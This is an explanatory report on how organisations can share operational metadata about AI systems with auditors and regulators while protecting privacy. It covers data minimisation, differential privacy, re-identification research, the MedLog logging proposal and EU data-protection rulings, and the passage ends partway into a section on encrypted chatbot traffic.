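# Sharing Operational Metadata for AI Oversight: Methods, Privacy and Limits

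## Who shares information about AI systems, and why not the raw records

Operational metadata is information about an AI system's activity that leaves out the content, such as when somebody used the system, which version of the model ran, how much computing the work took, and whether a person approved an action. The full records held by companies that build and run AI systems also contain private conversations, patient files, source code and business plans. Other parties have good reasons to want some of what these records contain. A hospital needs to know how its staff use an AI assistant, an auditor needs to know whether a model works as its maker claims, and a government needs to know how many serious incidents happened last year. Sharing metadata is a compromise that gives these parties some information without giving them the full records.

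In an invented example, a personnel manager at a hospital asks an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) to read an employee's sick-leave file and email that employee an offer to come back part-time. The agent opens the file, drafts the email, asks the manager for permission to send it, and sends it.

The full transcript of this task contains the manager's request, the employee's name and diagnosis, the agent's draft and the email itself. An overseer can use it to check almost anything about the task, including whether the agent revealed the diagnosis to someone who shouldn't know it, but anyone else who obtains the transcript can also read the employee's name and diagnosis.

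An event log without content contains much less information. The fields below come from *Monitoring*, Anthropic's documentation for its office agent Cowork, but the values are invented.

| Time | Event | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | User prompt | 212 characters |
| 09:14:06 | Request to the model | model version; 3,480 tokens (word fragments) in, 95 out |
| 09:14:07 | Tool result: read file | success; 41 milliseconds; 18,200 bytes |
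| 09:14:31 | Request to the model | 8,900 tokens in, 620 out |
| 09:15:10 | Tool decision: send email | accepted by the user |
| 09:15:11 | Tool result: send email | success; 900 milliseconds |

The diagnosis is gone, but an overseer can still see that a person approved this particular email and that the manager had at most 39 seconds to read it first.

Daily totals also leave out the individual tasks. The totals for the whole hospital might be 640 tasks, 2,310 tool calls, 118 emails sent and 9 emails that staff refused to let the agent send. Someone who receives these figures every day will notice if the refusal rate rises from 7 per cent to 20 per cent, but won't be able to tell why from the totals.

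The option furthest from sharing raw records is a yes-or-no statement, such as "The agent sent no email today without approval: yes." It reveals almost nothing about anyone, and its value depends entirely on its wording and on whether the recipient can trust it. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork's log separates actions that the user approved from actions that started automatically under existing permissions. If "approval" covers both, the statement would be true even if nobody looked at any of the emails that day.

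### Where content ends and metadata begins

Raw operational data are the full records of an AI system's activity, including prompts, answers, code, training data and complete agent logs. Operational metadata describe that activity without including its content. They include times, sizes, model version, tool category, computing use and incident type. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software logs, makes a similar division. It treats the model name, token counts, tool name and class of error as ordinary fields, but makes chat history, a developer's instructions to the model, and the arguments and results of tool calls opt-in. Content is opt-in because of storage costs, regulation, and the wish to give different people access to operational data and to user data. For production systems that handle sensitive material, OpenTelemetry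 recommends storing the content elsewhere and keeping only a reference to it in the log.

Some fields are hard to classify as either metadata or content. Every event in Cowork's log includes the user's email address and the paths of the folders that the user selected, even when the customer has left content capture off. If a manager selects the folder "Sick leave/J. Okafor", the log contains a name and a reason for absence. Tool names are also hard to classify. OpenTelemetry recommends recording them, but Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* documents, by default substitutes a placeholder for the names of tools that customers have connected themselves. Even a fingerprint (a short code that software computes from a text) can reveal the text. Claude Code reports a fingerprint of a company's settings only if the customer asks for it, because an outsider could recover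 a short settings file by guessing candidates and comparing their fingerprints.

Topic labels are the hardest case. "Return to work after surgery" looks like metadata and fits in the same column as a tool name, but a person or model had to read the conversation to write it. If only one conversation that day has the label, it describes one person's situation. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) points out that adding random error to a count does not protect a label that came from private text. A rough test is whether a program could have produced the value without reading the content. Times and sizes pass this test and topic labels fail it, but a value that passes can still be harmful, as the folder path shows.

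Removing names from a log does not necessarily anonymise it. If the hospital replaces the manager's email address with a code, the log is pseudonymised, which means the direct identifier is gone but someone can still reverse the code or link it to a person. Data are anonymised only when nobody can identify the individuals in them. SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance* (2025), a summary of guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, notes that only anonymised data fall outside data protection law.

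Linkage means joining records with each other or with outside information so that they point to a person or a company. Someone who can see both the agent's log and the hospital's mail server can match the 09:15:11 email to its recipient and learn who received a letter from the personnel office. Sometimes the columns of one table are enough. ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* shows a table of birthday months that identifies nobody, then a second table that includes ages, where four records stand out, two by age alone and two by age combined with other information. Taylor Wessing's *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* stresses that someone can be identifiable even to a reader who never learns their name, since the information can still affect them.

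### Contributors and recipients

A contributor supplies metadata, and a recipient receives it for oversight. Many organisations are both. The hospital, for example, receives a log from its agent software and might pass daily totals to a health regulator.

Developers, the companies that train AI models, hold the most detailed records: conversations, training runs, test results and reports of misuse. They also want to learn things from records they would rather not read in full. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model in a therapy app. The model's owner has to check that its answers meet the owner's guidelines without learning what any patient said. Cloud providers, which rent out the computers, know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and have an interest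 in knowing whether the customer is breaking their terms. Business customers, such as a hospital that uses an AI agent, want to know what the agent costs, which tools it uses, how often it fails and who approved what.

Auditors want to know how a model behaves and whether the model they tested is the one the public is using. Bluemke and colleagues borrow a scheme that sorts what a developer could show auditors into three kinds: the model itself, material for judging its risks (such as the developer's own test results), and material for rebuilding it (such as the training code). An auditor looking for bias may need only some of the first two kinds. AI companies would like warning of attacks and failures that their rivals have already encountered, preferably without telling those rivals about their own customers. Governments want to know who is training very large models, what has gone wrong,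 and whether companies obey the rules.

*Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, from OpenMined, a non-profit foundation that promotes privacy technology, argues for withholding raw data because auditors want "access to answers, not data". This is convincing when auditors can write down their questions beforehand, but less so when they are looking for a kind of failure that nobody has described yet, because finding one usually starts with reading the raw data.

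Some questions are about the content of conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and timestamps can't show whether ChatGPT's answers reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered to search its logs for conversations involving the plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer and ordered the company to produce 20 million logs, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The logs contain prompts and answers, with identifiers removed. They are a fraction of one per cent of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps, based on figures in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

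Wang held that OpenAI had not shown a danger to its users, given the de-identification and a protective order, which is a court's limit on who may see and use the material. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that reasoning in December. Its *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported a further order in March, for 88 million output logs from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text. OpenAI's rejected offer would have left the plaintiffs relying on the defendant to find the evidence, much as many proposed metadata schemes have the contributor search the records and give the recipient the result.

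Sharing data about AI systems can reveal people's private information or companies' secrets, and a measure that protects one can leave the other exposed. Releasing the sick-leave file would hurt the employee but reveal nothing to the hospital's competitors. The daily totals name no one, but a rival of the software's maker could use a few months of them to work out how much the hospital uses the product and roughly what it pays. A developer's total computing use contains no personal data, but it may be among the figures the developer guards most closely.

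### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides the most useful vocabulary for these arrangements. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot, for example, lets everybody learn the result without learning how a neighbour voted.

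Ordinary sharing falls short of this for several reasons. Whoever receives a copy can pass it on, and after that only legal or social sanctions restrain them, as with the 20 million ChatGPT logs. Proving one fact can also reveal others. A driver's licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows their address, and a date of birth cut out of the licence would convince no one. Similarly, the hospital can prove that a person approved the email by showing the log line, but that line also contains the manager's address and the folder path. Bluemke and colleagues add that a contributor can edit a record before sending it without the recipient being able to tell. A trusted inspector who sees everything would deal with these difficulties, but would be one more well-informed party whom somebody has to watch.

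Trask and colleagues break the goal into five properties. Applied to the hospital's agent, they look like this:

- Input privacy: a party can process information without seeing it. Ten hospitals work out their combined number of refused emails, and none of them sees another's number.
- Output privacy: the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to what went in. From the published total, nobody can tell whether one particular manager used the agent that day.
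- Input verification: the recipient can check where the information came from. A digital signature shows that the log came from the hospital's own system.
- Output verification: the recipient can check that the agreed computation took place. The regulator gets proof that the program which answered "yes" is the one it had approved.
- Flow governance: the parties with a stake control any change to the arrangement. The hospital, the regulator and the staff union must all agree before anyone adds a new question.

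Privacy and verification conflict because the easiest way to convince a sceptic is to disclose everything. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography has reduced this conflict, and audits that use cryptographic tools already exist. They also acknowledge that the five properties concern only how information is shared, not its purpose. An employer could build a system with all five properties and use it to rank staff by how fast they approve emails.

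### Differential privacy

Output privacy has a precise mathematical form. Differential privacy limits how much the data of any one protected unit (a conversation, a person or an organisation) can change what a recipient sees. A random procedure, usually the addition of noise to a statistic, produces the published result. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating artificial data under this guarantee, gives the standard definition. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and for every set S of possible results,

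Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The presence of one unit's data can make any result an observer might look for at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with D and D′ swapped, so an observer can't learn much from the data's absence either.

The smaller epsilon (ε) is, the stronger the protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the result is nearly as likely with a person's data as without. At ε = 1 it is about 2.7. The guide describes values under one as strong and values below ten as reasonable, but at ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee by itself. The argument for such values has to be that real attackers know far less than the attacker the definition assumes, who already knows every other record in the dataset.

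Delta (δ) is, loosely, the probability that the limit set by ε fails. It should be smaller than one divided by the number of units. For a million people, one common choice is about 1 in 4 million.

The Laplace mechanism protects a simple count by adding random noise drawn from a Laplace distribution. The average size of the noise is the most that one unit can change the count, divided by ε. The hospital's agent sent 118 emails. If each conversation leads to at most one email, then at ε = 1 noise with an average size of one is enough to hide any single conversation, and the hospital might publish 117 or 120.

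The guarantee still holds for anything a recipient later computes from the published figure, so long as the recipient does not go back to the private data. Each further release of statistics about the same people weakens the guarantee, so daily reports give less protection than yearly ones with the same noise. The organisation that adds the noise still sees all the private data, because the guarantee covers only what leaves that organisation.

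The figure also has to remain useful. In March 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, finalised guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, warns that small groups stand out more and may need more noise. But noise also distorts small counts more. An average error of 40 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

All of these results depend on what counts as one unit. Hiding a single conversation takes little noise, but it may protect a person badly. In the guide's example, a customer talks to a banking assistant many times, and the same account number appears in conversation after conversation. A guarantee for each conversation separately does not cover that repetition. To protect the person, all of that person's records have to count as one unit, which requires more noise. If a manager can send up to 40 emails a day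 through the agent, the average error at ε = 1 rises from one to 40, and the hospital's 118 might appear as 80 or 160. A cap on each person's contribution limits this error. Razeghi's method scales down the contribution of any user whose total exceeds a fixed limit, then adds noise.

Even then, the "person" protected is usually an account. The employee on sick leave never used the agent, but her details are in the manager's records, and perhaps in those of a payroll clerk and a company doctor, so a guarantee for each account holder does not fully cover her. *How to DP-fy Your Data* acknowledges the general problem. Protecting each real person would require a dataset in which every record reliably identifies everyone it concerns, and such datasets essentially do not exist.

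The unit can also be a whole company. A firm with secrets would ask for this, because noise that hides one manager leaves the hospital's total almost readable. According to the guide, training a language model under differential privacy typically takes tens of thousands of units. A dataset with that many users is small by industry standards, but that many hospitals or businesses would be very hard to find. Simple totals need fewer units, but a handful is still too few. If five AI developers add up their computing use and each wants its entire contribution hidden at ε = 1, the average error is at least a fifth of the total.

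## Reducing a log to the fields an overseer needs

Data minimisation means collecting, sharing and keeping only what a stated purpose requires. A contributor first states the question the log must answer, lists the fields needed to answer it and drops the others. The contributor then makes the remaining values less exact, replaces identifiers with codes, combines records into totals, withholds totals for small groups and sets a date for deleting what is left.

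Suppose a health regulator wants to know whether staff at the hospital in the earlier example really check the emails that their AI agent drafts. The regulator could ask how many of the emails the agent sent this week were approved by a person, and how many of those approvals came within ten seconds of the agent starting its draft. The hospital would need only a few of the log's fields to answer, whereas a request for "your agent logs" would give it no basis for leaving anything out.

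| In the hospital's log | What the hospital keeps for its report |
|---|---|
| Draft requested 09:14:31, decision 09:15:10 | "10 to 60 seconds", week 23 |
| Accepted by the user | Approved by a person |
| Tool: send email | Email |
| Manager's email address | Nothing |
| Folder path | Nothing |
| Prompt length, token counts, file size | Nothing |

The hospital then counts the records and might report 590 emails for the week, 540 of them approved by a person, including 160 approved within ten seconds. The regulator can see that about three in ten approvals were too quick for careful reading, without anyone outside the hospital learning who wrote to whom.

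### What each step protects and where it fails

Whoever writes the question also sets the threshold, here ten seconds, and a hospital can pick one that makes its staff look good. A fixed question also misses unforeseen problems. For example, an agent that sent carefully approved emails to the wrong people would do well on this measure.

Dropping a field protects people better than any later step, because a recipient can't leak, lose or hand to a court data it never received. But if a hospital leaves email length out of its report, a regulator who later suspects that staff skim long emails can't use the report to check. The remaining fields can also reveal a dropped one. A log with no "department" column still shows which records came from the payroll office if it lists a tool called "payroll".

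Coarsening means replacing an exact value with a broader one, such as an exact time with the week it falls in. Someone with access to the mail server can find the email sent at 09:15:11, but "week 23" matches all 590. The hospital has to calculate the 39 seconds between draft and decision before it coarsens the times, because two times rounded to the hour would usually show no gap. It also has to use the same bands in every report. If it publishes the number of approvals under ten seconds and later reissues the figure for approvals under twelve, a reader can subtract to get the number between ten and twelve, a much narrower band than the hospital meant to publish.

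Some questions require following a person without naming them. To find out whether a few managers account for most of the quick approvals, the regulator needs a code for each manager. The code should be random, and only the hospital should hold the list that links codes to names. A hash of the manager's email address is not a safe substitute, because anyone with the staff directory can hash every address and find the match. Even with random codes, if a complaint reveals which manager sent one particular email, anyone with the log can use the code on that record to find everything else the manager approved. Changing the codes every week limits this to one week of records, but it also prevents the regulator from seeing whether the same managers are careless month after month.

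Combining records into a summary hides most individual values, but some summary figures, such as a maximum, come directly from a single record. In *Metadata-Driven AI*, Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) give a language model a description of a table so that it can write a program to analyse the table without seeing any rows. For a public table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife, the description is about 4 kilobytes long, a three-hundredth of the table's size. It includes the range of repair costs, from 0 to 7,043,545. The top figure isn't needed to write the program, yet it reveals the exact bill for at least one collision.

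Withholding figures for small groups is the usual way to protect people in unusual categories. A hospital might withhold any figure that covers fewer than ten people, but published totals can reveal it. If the report gives 590 emails overall, 410 from administration and 173 from the clinics, the withheld figure for the legal office must be 7. The hospital therefore also has to withhold either the total or a second department's figure. Suppression also removes rare events, which may be the ones an overseer most needs to know about. Two emails that disclosed a diagnosis to the wrong patient would fall below any sensible threshold, so serious incidents need a separate reporting route.

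A deletion date limits what a future thief, litigant or curious employee can find. It has to cover backups and the recipient's copies, and allow enough time for people to notice problems. A hospital that deletes its detailed log after 30 days can't use it to investigate a complaint that arrives on day 45.

A contributor can keep more than it shares, for example by storing a detailed log for a year but sending out only weekly counts. The recipient can then come back with a new question. Pawlak and colleagues describe OpenSAFELY, a health research system that works roughly this way. Researchers write their analysis using randomly generated dummy data, the code runs where the real patient records are, and the researchers receive only outputs that pass a check for identifiable information. This approach takes the contributor more effort than sending a file, and the detailed log remains a target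 for as long as it exists.

### Counting how many records look alike

Whether coarsening has gone far enough depends on how many records share the same description. Suppose an AI company logs a million uses of its model in a day. It describes each by hour (24), country (50), model version (5), length band (10) and tool (20). The number of possible descriptions, or cells, is

24 × 50 × 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,200,000

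That is more cells than records, with an average of 0.83 records per cell, and many records will be alone in their cell. Anyone who knows roughly when and where a person used the model, and for what, has a good chance of finding that person's record and reading the other columns.

The company could instead report one day as a whole, 5 regions, 2 model families, 3 length bands, and tool use as yes or no:

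1 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60

Each cell now holds about 16,700 records on average. But the average is misleading, because usage is never even. Say that 60 per cent of records come from the largest region and 2 per cent from the smallest, that 97 per cent involve the newer model family, that 80 per cent are short and 1 per cent very long, and that 20 per cent involve a tool. If these features are independent of each other, the fullest cell holds about 372,000 records:

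1,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 372,000

The emptiest holds about one, a very long conversation with tools, on the old model, in the smallest region:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.20 ≈ 1

None of those features is very rare by itself, but the combination is, and because the shares multiply, each column the company adds makes it rarer. Dropping the model family would raise the smallest cell to about 40 records, which may be better than blurring every column a little more.

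A cell with many records isn't necessarily safe to publish either, because the records may all concern one person or customer. One customer's automated overnight job could produce all 16,700 records in a cell. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot project in Ho Chi Minh City that produced 3,406 records about 14 men and one woman, an average of 227 per patient. If someone split those records by sex, a rule against publishing cells with fewer than ten records would probably let the women's cell through, although every record in it concerns the same person. The threshold has to count people, or customers where the information being protected is commercial.

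### Subtracting one total from the next

Two reports that are harmless separately can reveal one customer's usage when compared. Suppose the agent's maker sends a regulator the daily task total for its hospital customers in one region. On Tuesday, 12 hospitals run 7,910 tasks. One contract ends that night, and on Wednesday the remaining 11 hospitals run 7,275. The difference is 635, close to the 640 tasks a day that the departing hospital had been running. Anyone who sees both totals and knows which hospital cancelled can estimate how heavily it used the product. A rival vendor could use that number to price an offer. Both totals cover more than ten hospitals, so a minimum group size of ten wouldn't have stopped either report.

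The estimate is slightly off because the other hospitals' use changed overnight. If each of the 11 typically varies by about 20 tasks from day to day, independently of the others, their total typically varies by about 66 tasks (20 times the square root of 11). The error would usually be around 10 per cent, small enough for most commercial purposes.

Deleting a customer's records can reveal its exact figure. If the departing hospital asks the maker to erase its records, and the maker reissues Tuesday's total without them, the total falls by 640 to 7,270. Anyone who has both totals can then work out the hospital's figure, which the deletion was meant to remove.

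The maker can hinder this by reporting quarterly, keeping the same group of hospitals for a whole year, or never reissuing old totals. It can also round the two daily totals to the nearest thousand, giving 8,000 and 7,000, so that the missing hospital could have run anywhere from 1 to 1,999 tasks. But rounding gives no general guarantee of privacy, and a reader with many rounded totals can narrow the range. A guarantee is possible with differential privacy, but with so few hospitals it would require adding a large random error to the totals.

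### MedLog, a record for medical AI

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard log that records each time an AI model runs in a medical setting. They modelled it on syslog, the standard for recording computer system events. Each record has nine fields.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | Times, server, event number, links to other steps of the same task |
| Model | Model and version, with references to its documentation |
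| User | The program that called the model and, where possible, the clinician's or patient's identifier |
| Target | The patient or insurance claim that the output concerns |
| Inputs | The data or prompt that the model received |
| Internal artifacts | Reasoning traces, retrieved documents, confidence scores |
| Outputs | What the clinician or patient sees |
| Outcomes | The treatment that followed and its result, where known |
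| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments |

Only the header and the model field of a MedLog record are clearly operational metadata. The user and target fields can identify people directly, for example by medical record number, and most of the rest is content. A hospital that sent complete records to a regulator would be sending raw operational data.

The pilots give good reasons for collecting this much. At the University Hospital of Bern, a model called BEACON warns intensive-care staff that a patient's circulation or breathing may soon fail. Clinicians had reported frequent alarms straight after admission. Records of 212 admissions confirmed that 16.5 per cent of all alarms came in the first hour, and the hospital stopped passing those alerts to physicians. A minimal log could have supported that decision, which required only the number of hours between admission and each alarm.

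The same records revealed a more dangerous fault, which nobody at the bedside could see. BEACON's risk score fell as a patient's last laboratory result got older, even for patients who deteriorated within eight hours. Finding this required a record that combined the age of the laboratory result, the score and the patient's later condition. Now that Noori and colleagues have found the fault, a hospital could watch for it with three coarse fields. But someone designing a minimal log beforehand would probably have left out the age of the laboratory results, because they had no reason to think it mattered.

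In another pilot, records from a model that predicts whether patients will turn up for appointments showed that it performed worse during severe weather. Monthly totals could easily have hidden the effect of a two-day storm.

MedLog includes some data minimisation. Internal artifacts are optional, and a hospital can record them continuously, for a random sample of cases, when a case looks risky, or more heavily after a major update. For large inputs such as scans, the log can hold a reference instead of a copy. Random sampling exposes fewer patients' data but easily misses rare failures. If a fault occurs 50 times, a 1 per cent sample has only about a 40 per cent chance of including even one case. Recording risky cases works better if staff already know how to recognise them.

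For outside oversight, it makes sense for the hospital to keep the full record and send the regulator a small extract. For BEACON, the extract might give the model version, the week, the number of alarms and the number of patients who deteriorated without an alarm.

### The ChatGPT logs

The prompts and answers, which minimisation usually removes first, are necessary evidence in the copyright suit against OpenAI. The order that Judge Stein upheld in January 2026 limits the number of records to 20 million but leaves their text intact except for identifiers.

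A random sample is enough to estimate how often ChatGPT copied articles. If it reproduced an article in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 200 examples. The sample would not include every instance, and the plaintiffs might want all of them when they calculate damages.

Removing identifiers protects people less in a conversation than in a table. Someone who tells ChatGPT about their illness, their employer and a quarrel with a neighbour may be recognisable to anyone who knows them, even after software has deleted every name. The users therefore depend heavily on the court's protective order. A MedLog record, by contrast, identifies the patient directly but can stay inside the hospital that treated them.

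### What EU law requires

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes minimisation a legal duty. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes for which an organisation uses them. "Adequate" means that an organisation can also hold too little. A log that records a manager's approval and a standing permission in the same way would be inadequate for the regulator's question about emails. Necessity depends on the purpose, so a purpose as vague as "AI safety" would justify almost any field. Neighbouring provisions require a specific purpose and limit how long an organisation may keep the data.

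The duty to minimise data protects people, not companies, so a developer has to rely on contracts and trade-secret law to protect figures such as the total computing power it uses. The duty also does not excuse a company from keeping records that another law requires, such as logs under the EU's AI Act.

The GDPR covers only personal data, so whether it applies to a coded log held by a recipient without the key depends on whether the log is still personal data in that recipient's hands. The main ruling on this question is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, handled the collapse of Banco Popular in 2017, then asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation.

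The SRB went through much the same steps as the hospital. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 participants, filtered out duplicates and sorted the rest by relevance and theme. It sent 1,104 of them to Deloitte, the firm that had carried out the valuation under discussion. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code so the SRB could later prove that someone had considered it. Only the SRB could connect a code to a name. But the SRB's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte, and some participants complained. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told them. The SRB replied that the comments weren't personal data by the time Deloitte received them.

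The Court rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data are always personal data. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it couldn't undo the protective measures and that those measures really prevented it from working out who wrote a comment, including by cross-checking with other information. The Court disregards a risk of identification that is insignificant in reality because the law forbids identification or because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

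The CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) explains that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation, not the recipient, can identify them. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The Court set aside a lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

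The ruling interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the courts read that regulation in line with the GDPR. Under the ruling, a coded log is still personal data on the hospital's own computers, and the hospital should tell staff about routine reports to a regulator when it starts collecting the log. The log may not be personal data for the regulator, but exact times could make it so if the regulator also receives complaints that mention when an email arrived. Coarsening the times can therefore affect the log's legal status as well as its risk. According to the Court, if a contributor passes data to someone who can reasonably identify the people in them, the data are personal for that recipient and, indirectly, for the contributor. This could apply to the agent's maker, which may have the managers' account details.

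### Guidance after the ruling and the proposed new definition

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a stricter line before the judgment. Its January 2025 guidelines (EDPB, 2025) treated pseudonymised data as personal if anyone could use additional information to attribute them to an individual. Its new draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026), is closer to the Court's position. In *It's all 'relative'*, Chatzitheodorou describes the draft's approach as specific to the recipient, so the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The EDPB invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

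A dispute about Google's search data has already tested these ideas. EU competition rules require Google's parent company, Alphabet, to anonymise its users and then share query and click data with rival search engines. In a May letter to the European Commission, Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, points out that this anonymisation covers only the person who typed the query. The GDPR still protects anyone the query is about, just as it protects the employee on sick leave.

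The letter also warns that measures suited to this case may not be enough in others. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the EDPB called the click data highly unique but still accepted anonymisation backed by contracts. Many schemes for sharing data for AI oversight would also rely on a recipient's promise not to identify anyone. The Court's examples of an insignificant risk were cases where identification is prohibited by law or practically impossible, and it isn't obvious that a contract meets either condition.

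In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a recipient-specific test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the text quoted by National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. This part resembles the ruling, but the text adds that the information doesn't become personal for that organisation merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person. That is hard to reconcile with what the Court said about passing data on. It would also make it easier for a regulator to forward the hospital's coded log to a third party with better means of identification.

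On 21 October 2026 the member states, meeting as the Council of the EU, rejected the change and agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. White also quotes the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". An earlier draft of the position from June, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), follows the Court on onward transfers, treating data as personal for both the sender and the receiver if the receiver can identify people. It also asks the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation is effective.

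Critics of the EDPB dislike that last idea. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that the authorities that turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" would read new exemptions just as narrowly. The objection has some force, since the Court corrected the EDPS on this point. Still, somebody has to say which techniques work, because contributors without guidance will tend either to share nothing or to call any coded file anonymous.

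The Council and the European Parliament can start negotiating once the Parliament agrees its own position, which it had not done when White reported on 22 October. Until a new law takes effect, the existing definition applies, and the hospital has to judge separately how easily each recipient could put names back on the records.

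## What the remaining metadata reveals about people

A log without names or content can still reveal private facts about people, either through linkage with outside information or through statistical inference. Inference uses patterns in the log to work out facts it doesn't record, since people who share a trait often leave similar patterns. For example, an analyst who sees that a coded user is active only between midnight and six can guess that this person works night shifts, without knowing who they are. If the analyst can also link the code to a name, they can connect that guess to a specific person.

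### Evidence from phone records

Many attempts at anonymisation have failed because the data could be linked to other sources. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* lists several cases. In one, researchers used the film site IMDb to identify users whose film ratings Netflix had released. In another, New York taxi records could be matched with press photographs to follow celebrities' rides.

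The best-known measurement of the risk is *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013), which used 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the antenna that the phone used. For 95 per cent of people, four of these points, picked at random, were enough to distinguish their records from everyone else's. To put a name to the records, someone would still have to learn the four places and times from elsewhere, such as social media posts. They could then see where else the person went.

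In the formula that de Montjoye and colleagues fitted, uniqueness falls as roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution, so coarsening the data a lot makes people only slightly more anonymous. With times in 15-hour blocks instead of single hours, four points were still enough to single out more than 60 per cent of people. Coarsening both time and location worked better, and the share fell below 40 per cent with seven-hour blocks and clusters of seven antennas.

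Making the dataset larger doesn't protect people much either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that four points would single out at least 73 per cent of people in a dataset of 20 million, and five points at least 90 per cent. Both figures are extrapolated from data on up to a million people. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a finding that someone who knew people's home and work addresses could identify up to 35 per cent of a network's users from just their two most-visited antennas.

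An AI log usually has no locations, but times alone can single people out. Suppose that 200 managers each use the agent in a quarter of their working hours, independently of one another. A colleague knows four particular hours in which one manager used it. The number of other managers who would match by chance is about

200 × (1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.8

Assuming an eight-hour working day, about 90 per cent of managers use the agent on any given day, so if the log shows only days, the colleague would need to know about 50 of them to narrow the field as far. Coarsening helps much more here than in the phone records, because a row recording only that someone used the agent on Tuesday describes most managers. Real habits are less uniform, though, and gaps also help identify people. A manager who takes a fortnight's holiday at an unusual time leaves ten working days without a record, and hardly anyone else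 will have the same gap.

The standard evidence on inference also comes from phones. *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) studied volunteers who installed an Android app that logged their calls and texts without the content. Sophos reports that there were 823 volunteers, and the researchers checked some of the results against their Facebook accounts. Stanford's press release, *Scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), reports about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. One participant had called a cardiologist, a drugstore and the hotline for a heart-monitoring device, and so probably had an irregular heartbeat. A commentary quoted by MindBlog (2016) adds inferences of a multiple sclerosis relapse, the purchase of an automatic rifle and a plan to grow marijuana.

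These inferences are easy because a phone number often identifies a business, and the business identifies the subject of the call. But the inferences can be wrong. One woman had a long early-morning call with her sister. Two days later she made several calls to a clinic run by Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, and she called the clinic again over the following weeks. Sophos describes her as pregnant, while the commentary lists an abortion. The calls alone don't show which is right, and either guess could harm her.

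Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was "small and unrepresentative" and their machine learning rudimentary (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). The study therefore does not reliably establish how often call records expose illnesses in the general population, but it does show that fairly simple methods can expose them.

A dataset can also expose people who aren't in it. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* finds that the movements of a person's acquaintances can replace up to 94 per cent of the predictive information in that person's own movements. The figure is up to 85 per cent for strangers who arrive at the same places at similar times. The manager's log exposes the hospital employee on sick leave in a similar way.

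### Guessing the model and the task from encrypted traffic

When someone uses a chatbot over the internet, encryption hides the words but not the size, timing and direction of the packets that carry them. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it, so the timing of the packets reflects when each piece was written. An internet provider, or someone on the same café wi-fi, can record that timing.

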